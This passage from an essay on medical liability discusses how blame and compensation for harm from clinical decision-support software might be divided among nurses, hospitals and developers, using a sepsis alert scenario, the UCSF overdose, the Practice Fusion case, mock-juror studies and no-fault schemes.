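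A duty to keep logs is useful even without a duty to disclose them. Under the AI Act, regulators can demand the logs that developers control, and a regulator that compares a hundred hospitals may find a fault that no single family could prove. Hospitals can also use their own logs to correct the software. But on Bovens's definition, accountability requires a forum that can question the actor, and a log that only its owner may read doesn't create one. A hospital could even use its log to avoid questions, by volunteering the record of the nurse's click to show that the software gave a warning while claiming privilege over the committee's minutes.

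The nurse has as much reason to object to that as the family does. At a disciplinary hearing, the nurse may need the alert's past accuracy, the staffing figures and the forty comments to show why closing the alert was understandable, but the hospital that brought the complaint holds all three. A fairer rule would require a hospital or developer that relies on any part of a decision record against someone to give that person the rest of it, including the settings in force and the reasons for them.

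## Dividing responsibility among clinicians, hospitals and developers

Suppose the nurse does get the rest of the record, and a court accepts all four candidates from the but-for test as causes of the sepsis death. The argument's third premise is that whoever caused the harm, and could have known and acted otherwise, should be held responsible for it. This includes the nurse, the managers who raised the threshold and whoever should have read the comments. The premise gives no way to divide the blame or the damages among them.

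Counting causes doesn't settle it either, because the result depends on how the failures are grouped. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) applies a method from game theory to the division of damages. Each failure's share is the fraction of all possible orders of the failures in which it completes the harm. If all *n* failures were necessary, each comes last in 1/*n* of the orders, so the shares are equal. In the sepsis case, the hospital raised the threshold and left the comments unread, and the nurse closed the alert and didn't phone the doctor. With four failures, each side would bear half. But an investigator could equally well treat closing the alert and not phoning as a single failure, which would cut the nurse's share to a third. A log that splits the nurse's conduct into many entries and the managers' into one would therefore increase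 the nurse's share, even though the events were the same.

### Five rules for sharing responsibility

People who write about liability usually appeal to some mixture of control, knowledge, ability to prevent the harm, benefit and ability to pay. In the sepsis case these point in different directions:

| Basis | Nurse | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The response at 05:00 | The threshold, the menu and the staffing | The model |
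| Knowledge | Saw the alert, but perhaps not how often alerts were right | Had the outcome data and the forty comments | Knew the model, but never received the comments |
| Ability to prevent | Could have examined the patient | Could have kept the threshold at 50 or read the comments | Could have tested the model on patients who take beta-blockers |
| Benefit | Fewer interruptions | Staff time saved | Licence fees |
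| Ability to pay | Very little | Insurance | Insurance, if the company has enough |

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US physicians, released a framework on 13 October 2026 for AI agents that perform clinical functions. According to Kallur, it directs health care providers to assign accountability by each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent or reduce harm. Combining these criteria is sensible because each is inadequate alone. If only control counted, the nurse would be blamed for the click regardless of what the nurse knew. Knowledge must include what a party should have found out, or the hospital would benefit from leaving its comments unread.

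The argument for assigning responsibility by benefit is that whoever profits from a risk should pay for the harm it causes. At five minutes per false alarm, raising the threshold saved staff about eight hours for every 1,000 admissions, while ten patients with sepsis went without an alert. If the hospital doesn't pay for the resulting harm, it keeps the savings and the patients bear the losses. But under this rule the hospital would owe just as much if 60 had been the right threshold, so the rule doesn't show whether the managers did anything wrong. Ability to pay has even less to do with conduct. Few nurses could pay $1 million, but a nurse who knowingly ignored a dying patient should still be held responsible.

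Control, knowledge and the ability to prevent the harm are reasons to make someone explain what happened and perhaps take the blame, while having benefited and being able to pay are reasons to make someone compensate the patient's family. Lawsuits tend to merge blame and compensation, because the family must prove that somebody behaved badly to get money.

### What each precaution would have cost

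The best-known legal version of the ability-to-prevent rule comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who in a 1947 case about a runaway barge compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. A party is careless if it skips a precaution for which

*B* < *PL*.

We can try this with the invented figures. Suppose an examination takes five minutes and always detects sepsis, and early treatment lowers the risk of death from 30% to 20%, saving one patient in ten. For the comments, suppose the hospital has 20,000 admissions a year, reading a year's comments takes eight hours, and the developer's correction raises the detection rate for patients on beta-blockers to match that for other patients, without adding false alarms.

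| Precaution | Staff time per 1,000 admissions | Deaths avoided | Staff time per death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine every patient who sets off an alert at 60 | 10.4 hours | 3 | 3.5 hours |
| Keep the threshold at 50 and examine the extra patients | 8.75 hours | 1 | 8.75 hours |
| Read the comments and get the model corrected | 0.6 hours | 0.25 | 2.4 hours, plus the developer's costs |

A few hours of work is a small burden compared with the loss of a life, so the nurse, the managers and the comment reader all fail Hand's test by a wide margin. The table does not single out one of them, but it undermines the idea that the least burdensome precaution is always far from the bedside, which people who sympathise with clinicians tend, reasonably, to assume.

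But the nurse's figure depends on having five minutes to spare. An alert at 60 has a 24% chance of being right, and early treatment saves one septic patient in ten, so each examination has about a 2.4% chance of saving a life. The nurse was right to stay with another unstable patient if leaving for five minutes would have raised that patient's risk of death by more than 2.4 percentage points. The hospital decides how often its nurses face that choice. The managers also have a defence, because the figures in the table hold only if staff would examine 230 patients as carefully as 125.

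### The UCSF overdose

One overdose shows how far blame can spread even when investigators know nearly every step that led to it. In July 2013 Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare disease, was at the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a colonoscopy. He needed one tablet of the antibiotic Septra but swallowed 38½, and he had a major seizure before recovering. Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician, reconstructed the error in *The Overdose* (2015), a series of articles drawn from his book *The Digital Doctor*.

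The resident, Jenny Lucca, had ordered the correct tablet, which contains 160 milligrams of the main ingredient. But hospital policy required weight-based doses for children under 40 kilograms, and Pablo weighed 38.6. The calculated dose was 193 milligrams. Because the tablet differed from this by more than 5%, policy also required the pharmacist to ask Lucca to enter the order again. She typed 160, but the screen was set to milligrams per kilogram, so the software multiplied 160 by 38.6 and ordered more than 6,000 milligrams.

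| Step | What the person did | What the design contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Lucca typed 160 and closed an overdose alert | The unit was per kilogram, and the alert looked like the trivial ones |
| Check | The pharmacist closed a similar alert and approved the order | The hospital had set no absolute maximum dose |
| Packing | None; a robot packed the tablets | The robot followed the order |
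| Giving the drug | The nurse scanned the tablets and gave them | The scanner compared the tablets with the order, which was wrong |

GBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016) describes the nurse's part. Brooke Levitt, who had worked at the hospital for ten months, thought the dose was large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned a tablet instead, and the scanner confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the patient, Pablo, was in a research programme.

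Lucca, the pharmacist and Levitt all meet the third premise. Each was a but-for cause, and each could have discovered the error by stopping to check. Levitt had the best chance because she had a cup half full of pills, while the others saw only a number on a screen. Whoever chose the default unit and whoever decided against a maximum dose also meet the premise. There were sensible reasons for both decisions. Dosing by weight protects small children from adult doses, and a hospital that treats rare diseases sometimes needs unusual doses.

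KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) reports that the hospital's own analysis found many faults in the system. Wachter uses the psychologist James Reason's image of stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which an accident happens when the holes line up. In a passage on Longreads, he argues that most errors come from competent people trying to do the right thing, and that strengthening the layers works better than trying to eliminate human error.

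That is good advice for preventing the next overdose, but it can become an excuse if the inquiry stops at "the system", because people decided where its safeguards would be weak. The alerts are the clearest example. In *The Doctor*, a chapter of his book, Wachter writes that Lucca found them a constant nuisance, and that even ordering Tylenol every four hours for a feverish child set one off. When a hospital gives the same kind of warning for routine Tylenol and a 39-fold overdose, its staff learn to dismiss both. The people in charge of the alerts probably deserve more of the blame than any of the three who dismissed or overrode a doubt that day. The complete record supports that judgement but doesn't establish what percentage of the blame each person deserves, and someone who thought Levitt's doubts should have been decisive could cite the same record.

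### Practice Fusion

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that gave doctors' offices free health record software, agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations by the US Department of Justice. It admitted taking nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer in return for building an alert about pain, which the manufacturer's marketing staff helped to design. Later reporting identified the manufacturer as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. The alert prompted doctors to record a patient's pain and then a treatment plan, and its list of options included extended-release opioids in cases where accepted medical guidelines did not favour them. The alert appeared more than 230 million times between 2016 and 2019.

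An investigator who had only the decision record for one of those prescriptions would see an alert, a doctor's account, a click on a listed option and a prescription. Every entry would be true, and the prescription would look like an ordinary case of a clinician exercising judgement. The important evidence was in emails and contracts from before the first alert, in which the companies discussed how many more prescriptions the alert would produce.

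The rules for sharing responsibility all point to the companies, because they controlled the content, knew about the payment and took the profit. A doctor could have compared the listed options with the guidelines, and perhaps should have, but could hardly have guessed that a drug company had paid for a place on the list.

The case also exposes a gap in the third premise, because a company can be held accountable without being shown to have caused harm. Taking the payment was itself a crime, so Practice Fusion had to answer for how it had designed the alert whether or not prosecutors could trace an overdose to it. A regulator who waited for a traceable victim would often act too late. Few design choices are corrupt, and bereaved families lack the prosecutors' powers to obtain documents. But the case is a strong reason for every design record to include who paid for a feature and what they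 hoped to gain.

### Crumple zones and liability sinks

When many people are responsible for an automated system's failure, the person nearest the controls may get more than a fair share of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the operator, who had limited control over what happened. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they had to take over suddenly from automation that had left them little practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

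Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence*. They examine the usual arrangement, in which software makes a recommendation and a clinician accepts or rejects it. The clinician has little influence over the recommendation but takes on legal responsibility for the result, as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. The law encourages this because patients have a familiar way to sue over careless treatment, while claims about software are harder to bring. One remedy they propose is for software to supply information without a recommendation, so that clinicians make decisions that are properly their own.

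Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a hospital buying software that outperforms its doctors. The hospital reduces the doctors' role to checking the output, then gives each of them more patients because checking is quick. The doctors soon approve nearly everything. Giorgetti and colleagues warn that human oversight would then mainly serve to identify someone to hold accountable. They argue that clinicians' share of the blame may be out of proportion to their part in the decision, not that clinicians are blameless.

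Clinicians seem to expect to be held responsible. For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) interviewed 40 people in one English hospital organisation, including 28 clinicians, and found that clinicians felt ultimately liable for outcomes even when they relied on AI. Official guidance supports this expectation. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors remain responsible even if an employer supplies the AI (Payne, 2024, *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*).

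Feeling liable does not mean having to pay, and court rulings are mixed. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, which a US appeals court decided in 2022, a doctor approved a batch of orders with one click instead of scrolling through them. As a result, staff did not monitor a patient continuously, and she suffered a severe, permanent disability. She settled with the hospital and sued the company that made the record software. Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023) explains that the trial court ruled for the company, partly because its software met government standards, but the appeals court reversed that ruling, so the case against the company could continue despite the doctor's careless click.

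In England, a public hospital normally pays for its employees' negligence through a state scheme, so the sepsis nurse would be unlikely to pay anything there but could still lose a job, a licence or a reputation. The term "liability sink" is therefore slightly misleading in public hospitals, where the greater danger is that clinicians take the blame while their employer pays.

### How mock jurors treat a logged disagreement

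The best evidence on whether a record of disagreement increases blame comes from the experiment with more than 1,300 American adults that Brown University publicised. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) report it in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Participants read about a patient who sued a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. These shares sided with the patient:

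| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found the abnormality, but the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

When the radiologist disagreed with a correct AI, the share of people who sided against the radiologist was 16.6 percentage points higher for the brain bleed and 13.5 points higher for the cancer than when no AI was used. When the radiologist agreed with a wrong AI, the share was only 6.3 and 1.7 points lower, and those differences could be due to chance. A radiologist worried about lawsuits therefore has more to lose than to gain from the log.

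This is partly rational. A flagged scan deserves a closer look, and missing something after a warning is worse than missing it without one. But jurors see a biased sample of the disagreements between radiologists and the AI. Suppose half of the AI's flags are false, and a radiologist rejects all of the false ones and one in twenty of the true ones. Among 100 flags, the radiologist rejects 50 correctly and 2.5 wrongly, and so is right in about 95% of the disagreements. Only the other 5% can lead to a lawsuit for a missed disease, so those are the ones jurors see.

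Bernstein and colleagues tested whether information about the AI's error rates would help the radiologist's defence. Participants who learned that half of the scans the AI flagged contained no abnormality were clearly more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with it about the brain bleed. Others learned that only 1% of the scans the AI passed as clear contained an abnormality. When the AI had also missed the bleed, this information cut the share siding with the patient from 50.0% to 34.0%, presumably because the case now seemed unusually difficult. The effects were smaller for lung cancer. For the sepsis nurse, the equivalent figure is the 76% of alerts at the threshold of 60 that were false, which a jury would learn only if someone obtained the hospital's data.

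*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an earlier experiment that varied the advice itself. Each of 2,000 US adults read one of four stories in which a doctor's choice of treatment harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Doctors who rejected advice to give unusual care, and gave standard care instead, got no similar benefit. Accepting the advice was never clearly riskier for the doctor than rejecting it, which is worrying given how often clinicians accept wrong advice.

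Both experiments used short written stories, and participants decided alone. A real jury hears experts, receives instructions from a judge and argues for hours, which could strengthen or weaken these effects. Neither experiment let participants blame a hospital or a developer, so both measured attitudes to the clinician, not how people would divide responsibility.

### What doctors, hospitals and developers want

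An AMA survey (2026) found that 81% of physicians use AI in their work and rank clear liability frameworks highest among the regulatory actions that would build trust. The AMA published its own liability framework on 29 October. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the framework gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to serve as the safeguard against AI harming patients when they don't control much of its development and use.

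The AMA's governing body went further on 9 November, and the organisation will seek laws to protect physicians from liability when they choose not to use an AI tool or decline its advice (NewsBreak, *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*). Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, adds that it wants similar protection for physicians who use a tool as intended and still harm a patient. Vendors would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data. Hospitals, insurers and others that require a product's use would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

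Protecting doctors who decline advice addresses a real problem, since the mock jurors punished disagreement. But if lawmakers wrote both protections broadly, doctors could accept or reject advice without fear of liability and would have no legal reason to check it. A doctor could even refuse a tool that had been proven to save lives and not be liable to the patients who died. Under a narrower law, declining advice would not in itself be evidence of negligence, but the doctor would still be liable for failing to examine the patient. This would protect a doctor who closed the sepsis alert after a proper examination, but not one who closed it unread. The policy concerns physicians, so it would not protect the nurse.

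Medical Protection, a British not-for-profit body that defends health professionals, warns that clinicians may face negligence claims both for rejecting good advice and for following bad advice. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) describes its call for reform and the legal background. Courts have held that software alone is not a "product" under Britain's Consumer Protection Act of 1987, although this isn't entirely settled. A patient therefore generally has to prove that somebody was careless. The EU has closed this gap with its new Product Liability Directive.

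The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that explains how existing English law applies to new technology, took a similar view of the Act in a draft statement earlier in 2026. AI inside a physical product such as a smart fridge would fall under the Act, but standalone AI essentially would not. The taskforce also noted that negligence law is flexible enough for a court to examine everyone in the supply chain. Phillips agrees that a court could blame both a hospital that deployed AI irresponsibly and a manufacturer that exaggerated its effectiveness. But no body of case law yet establishes the standard that doctors or hospitals must meet. The AMA and Medical Protection both represent people who would gain from the reforms they propose, as do the groups on the other side.

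Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers to monitor performance, because flaws in opaque systems are hard to find from outside. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the US regulator to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring duties that ignore a product's actual risk. Hospitals can't inspect the model, but developers depend on them to learn which patients deteriorated. If neither has to monitor, faults like the one with beta-blockers will persist.

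Contracts often determine who will pay before any court assigns fault. An indemnity clause is a promise by one party to cover another's losses. Suppose a jury awards the sepsis family $1 million and puts 50% of the fault on the developer, 30% on the hospital and 20% on the nurse, whose share the hospital pays. Without a clause, the hospital and the developer pay $500,000 each. If the hospital promised to indemnify the developer for all claims, it pays the full $1 million regardless of how the jury divided the fault. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's October framework opposes such clauses. In remarks republished by Medical Brief, the law professor Glenn Cohen said that parties may blame one another in court and may already have a contract that shifts liability between them.

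A limited indemnity for the developer can be fair. If a hospital sets a threshold against the developer's written advice, the developer shouldn't pay for the result. But a clause that also covers faults in the model removes the developer's financial reason to find them, and a small clinic has little power to refuse such a clause.

Licence terms can also help a developer avoid liability in the first place. In the Alabama case *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (FindLaw), Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for heart tests in 2015 after his father died of a heart defect. The clinic sent his results to HeartWise, whose software generated a report that classed his heart ultrasound as normal. Seventeen days after a nurse practitioner went through the report with him, he collapsed and died of an inherited heart condition. A HeartWise brochure had promised to save patients months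 of searching for the right diagnosis, but in court the company described its program as screening, not diagnosis, and argued that any duty belonged only to the clinic and its doctors. Bettelheim reports that HeartWise escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to the doctors. The licence is reasonable evidence of how the companies divided the work, but since Sampson was not a party to it, it is a poor reason to deny a patient's family a claim against one of them.

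### Paying without tracing fault

Because dividing fault is so difficult, the law could make compensation depend on it less. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm from its product even if it took every reasonable care. The family doesn't have to prove what the developer should have known, and the company has a reason to look for faults its customers haven't reported. But the family usually still has to show a defect. If a hospital chose the threshold for a score sold as catching 60% of sepsis cases, the score is not obviously defective when it misses one of the other 40%.

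Dropping the requirement of a defect would give developers a strong reason to recommend thresholds that produce too many alerts. A developer that had to pay for every missed case but nothing for false alarms would prefer an alert for every patient with any risk at all, even though hospitals would complain that the alerts exhausted their staff.

Enterprise liability makes the organisation pay for negligent care whichever member of staff was at fault. Abraham and Weiler proposed it for American hospitals in *Enterprise Medical Liability and the Evolution of the American Health Care System* (1994). It suits decision support well because the hospital chooses the software, the threshold and the staffing, and can try to recover money from the developer more easily than a family can. The family must prove that someone in the chain was careless, but not who. Enterprise liability shares the disadvantage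 Thompson identified in holding only organisations to account, since the managers who chose the threshold of 60 need never explain themselves. A fault in the model may also stay hidden if it causes one or two claims a year at each of 100 hospitals and none of them thinks it worth suing the developer.

New Zealand goes further with no-fault compensation. Since 2005, it has paid people for injuries from medical treatment without requiring proof of error, and in return it bars most lawsuits for compensation. The scheme also covers failures to treat a patient in time. A separate official, the Health and Disability Commissioner, investigates complaints about care. This separation helps accountability because staff can explain a mistake to the Commissioner without affecting whether a family gets paid.

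But a no-fault fund must still decide whether treatment caused the injury. In the earlier figures, 30 of 100 patients die after late treatment for sepsis, and the delay causes ten of those deaths. A fund that pays only when delay was more likely than not the cause would pay nobody, while one that pays all 30 families would spend three times the cost of the harm.

At the threshold of 60, the software also misses 20 of every 50 patients with sepsis. If alerts would have saved two of them, full compensation at $1 million each would cost $2,000 per admission. Yet those two patients were no worse off than in a hospital without the software, which would pay nothing for similar deaths. A fund that charged only hospitals using decision support could therefore discourage hospitals from buying software that saves lives. To avoid this, the fund would have to cover late treatment everywhere, as New Zealand's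 scheme does, which would cost much more.

### Assigning responsibilities in advance

All these schemes can pay the family, but on their own they don't explain the threshold. Another approach is to assign duties before anything goes wrong and check afterwards whether each person performed them. Britain has done this in banking since 2016. Banks must give regulators a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities, and a regulator can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

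For the sepsis score, the list might look like this:

| Duty | Owner | What would count as failing |
|---|---|---|
| Justify the threshold | The head of the sepsis committee | No estimate of missed cases before the change |
| Read comments and pass on patterns | A named patient safety doctor | Forty similar comments unread |
| Give nurses time to examine flagged patients | The director of nursing | Staffing below the agreed level |
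| Test the model on large patient groups | A named manager at the developer | No test on patients who take common heart drugs |
| Examine the patient or call for help | The nurse on duty | Closing the alert without doing either |

An investigator could check every row without knowing whether the failure caused this patient's death. Several people could have failed at once, and one person's failure wouldn't excuse another's. A safety doctor who never opened the comments should explain why, even if an expert later concludes that the patient would have died anyway.

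The list can't cover faults that nobody foresees, and it may leave gaps between duties. The developer's test might have omitted beta-blockers for good reasons, and the hospital's comments would then have been the only warning. Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, contrast distributing responsibilities among the parties with sharing them, and argue for joint accountability, partly to discourage scapegoating. Their argument applies to the comments, which were useful only if the hospital sent them and the developer investigated. But when everyone shares a duty, it can easily be neglected. It would be safer to give the hospital a deadline for sending reports and the developer a deadline for answering them, with a named person responsible on each side.

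A hospital could also abuse the list by putting a junior employee's name beside a duty that only a director can carry out. If the safety doctor has no time to read the comments, or no power to get an answer from the developer, the hospital has only chosen in advance whom to blame. So each entry needs to state the staff time, data access and authority that go with the duty, and the director who granted them should sign it too.
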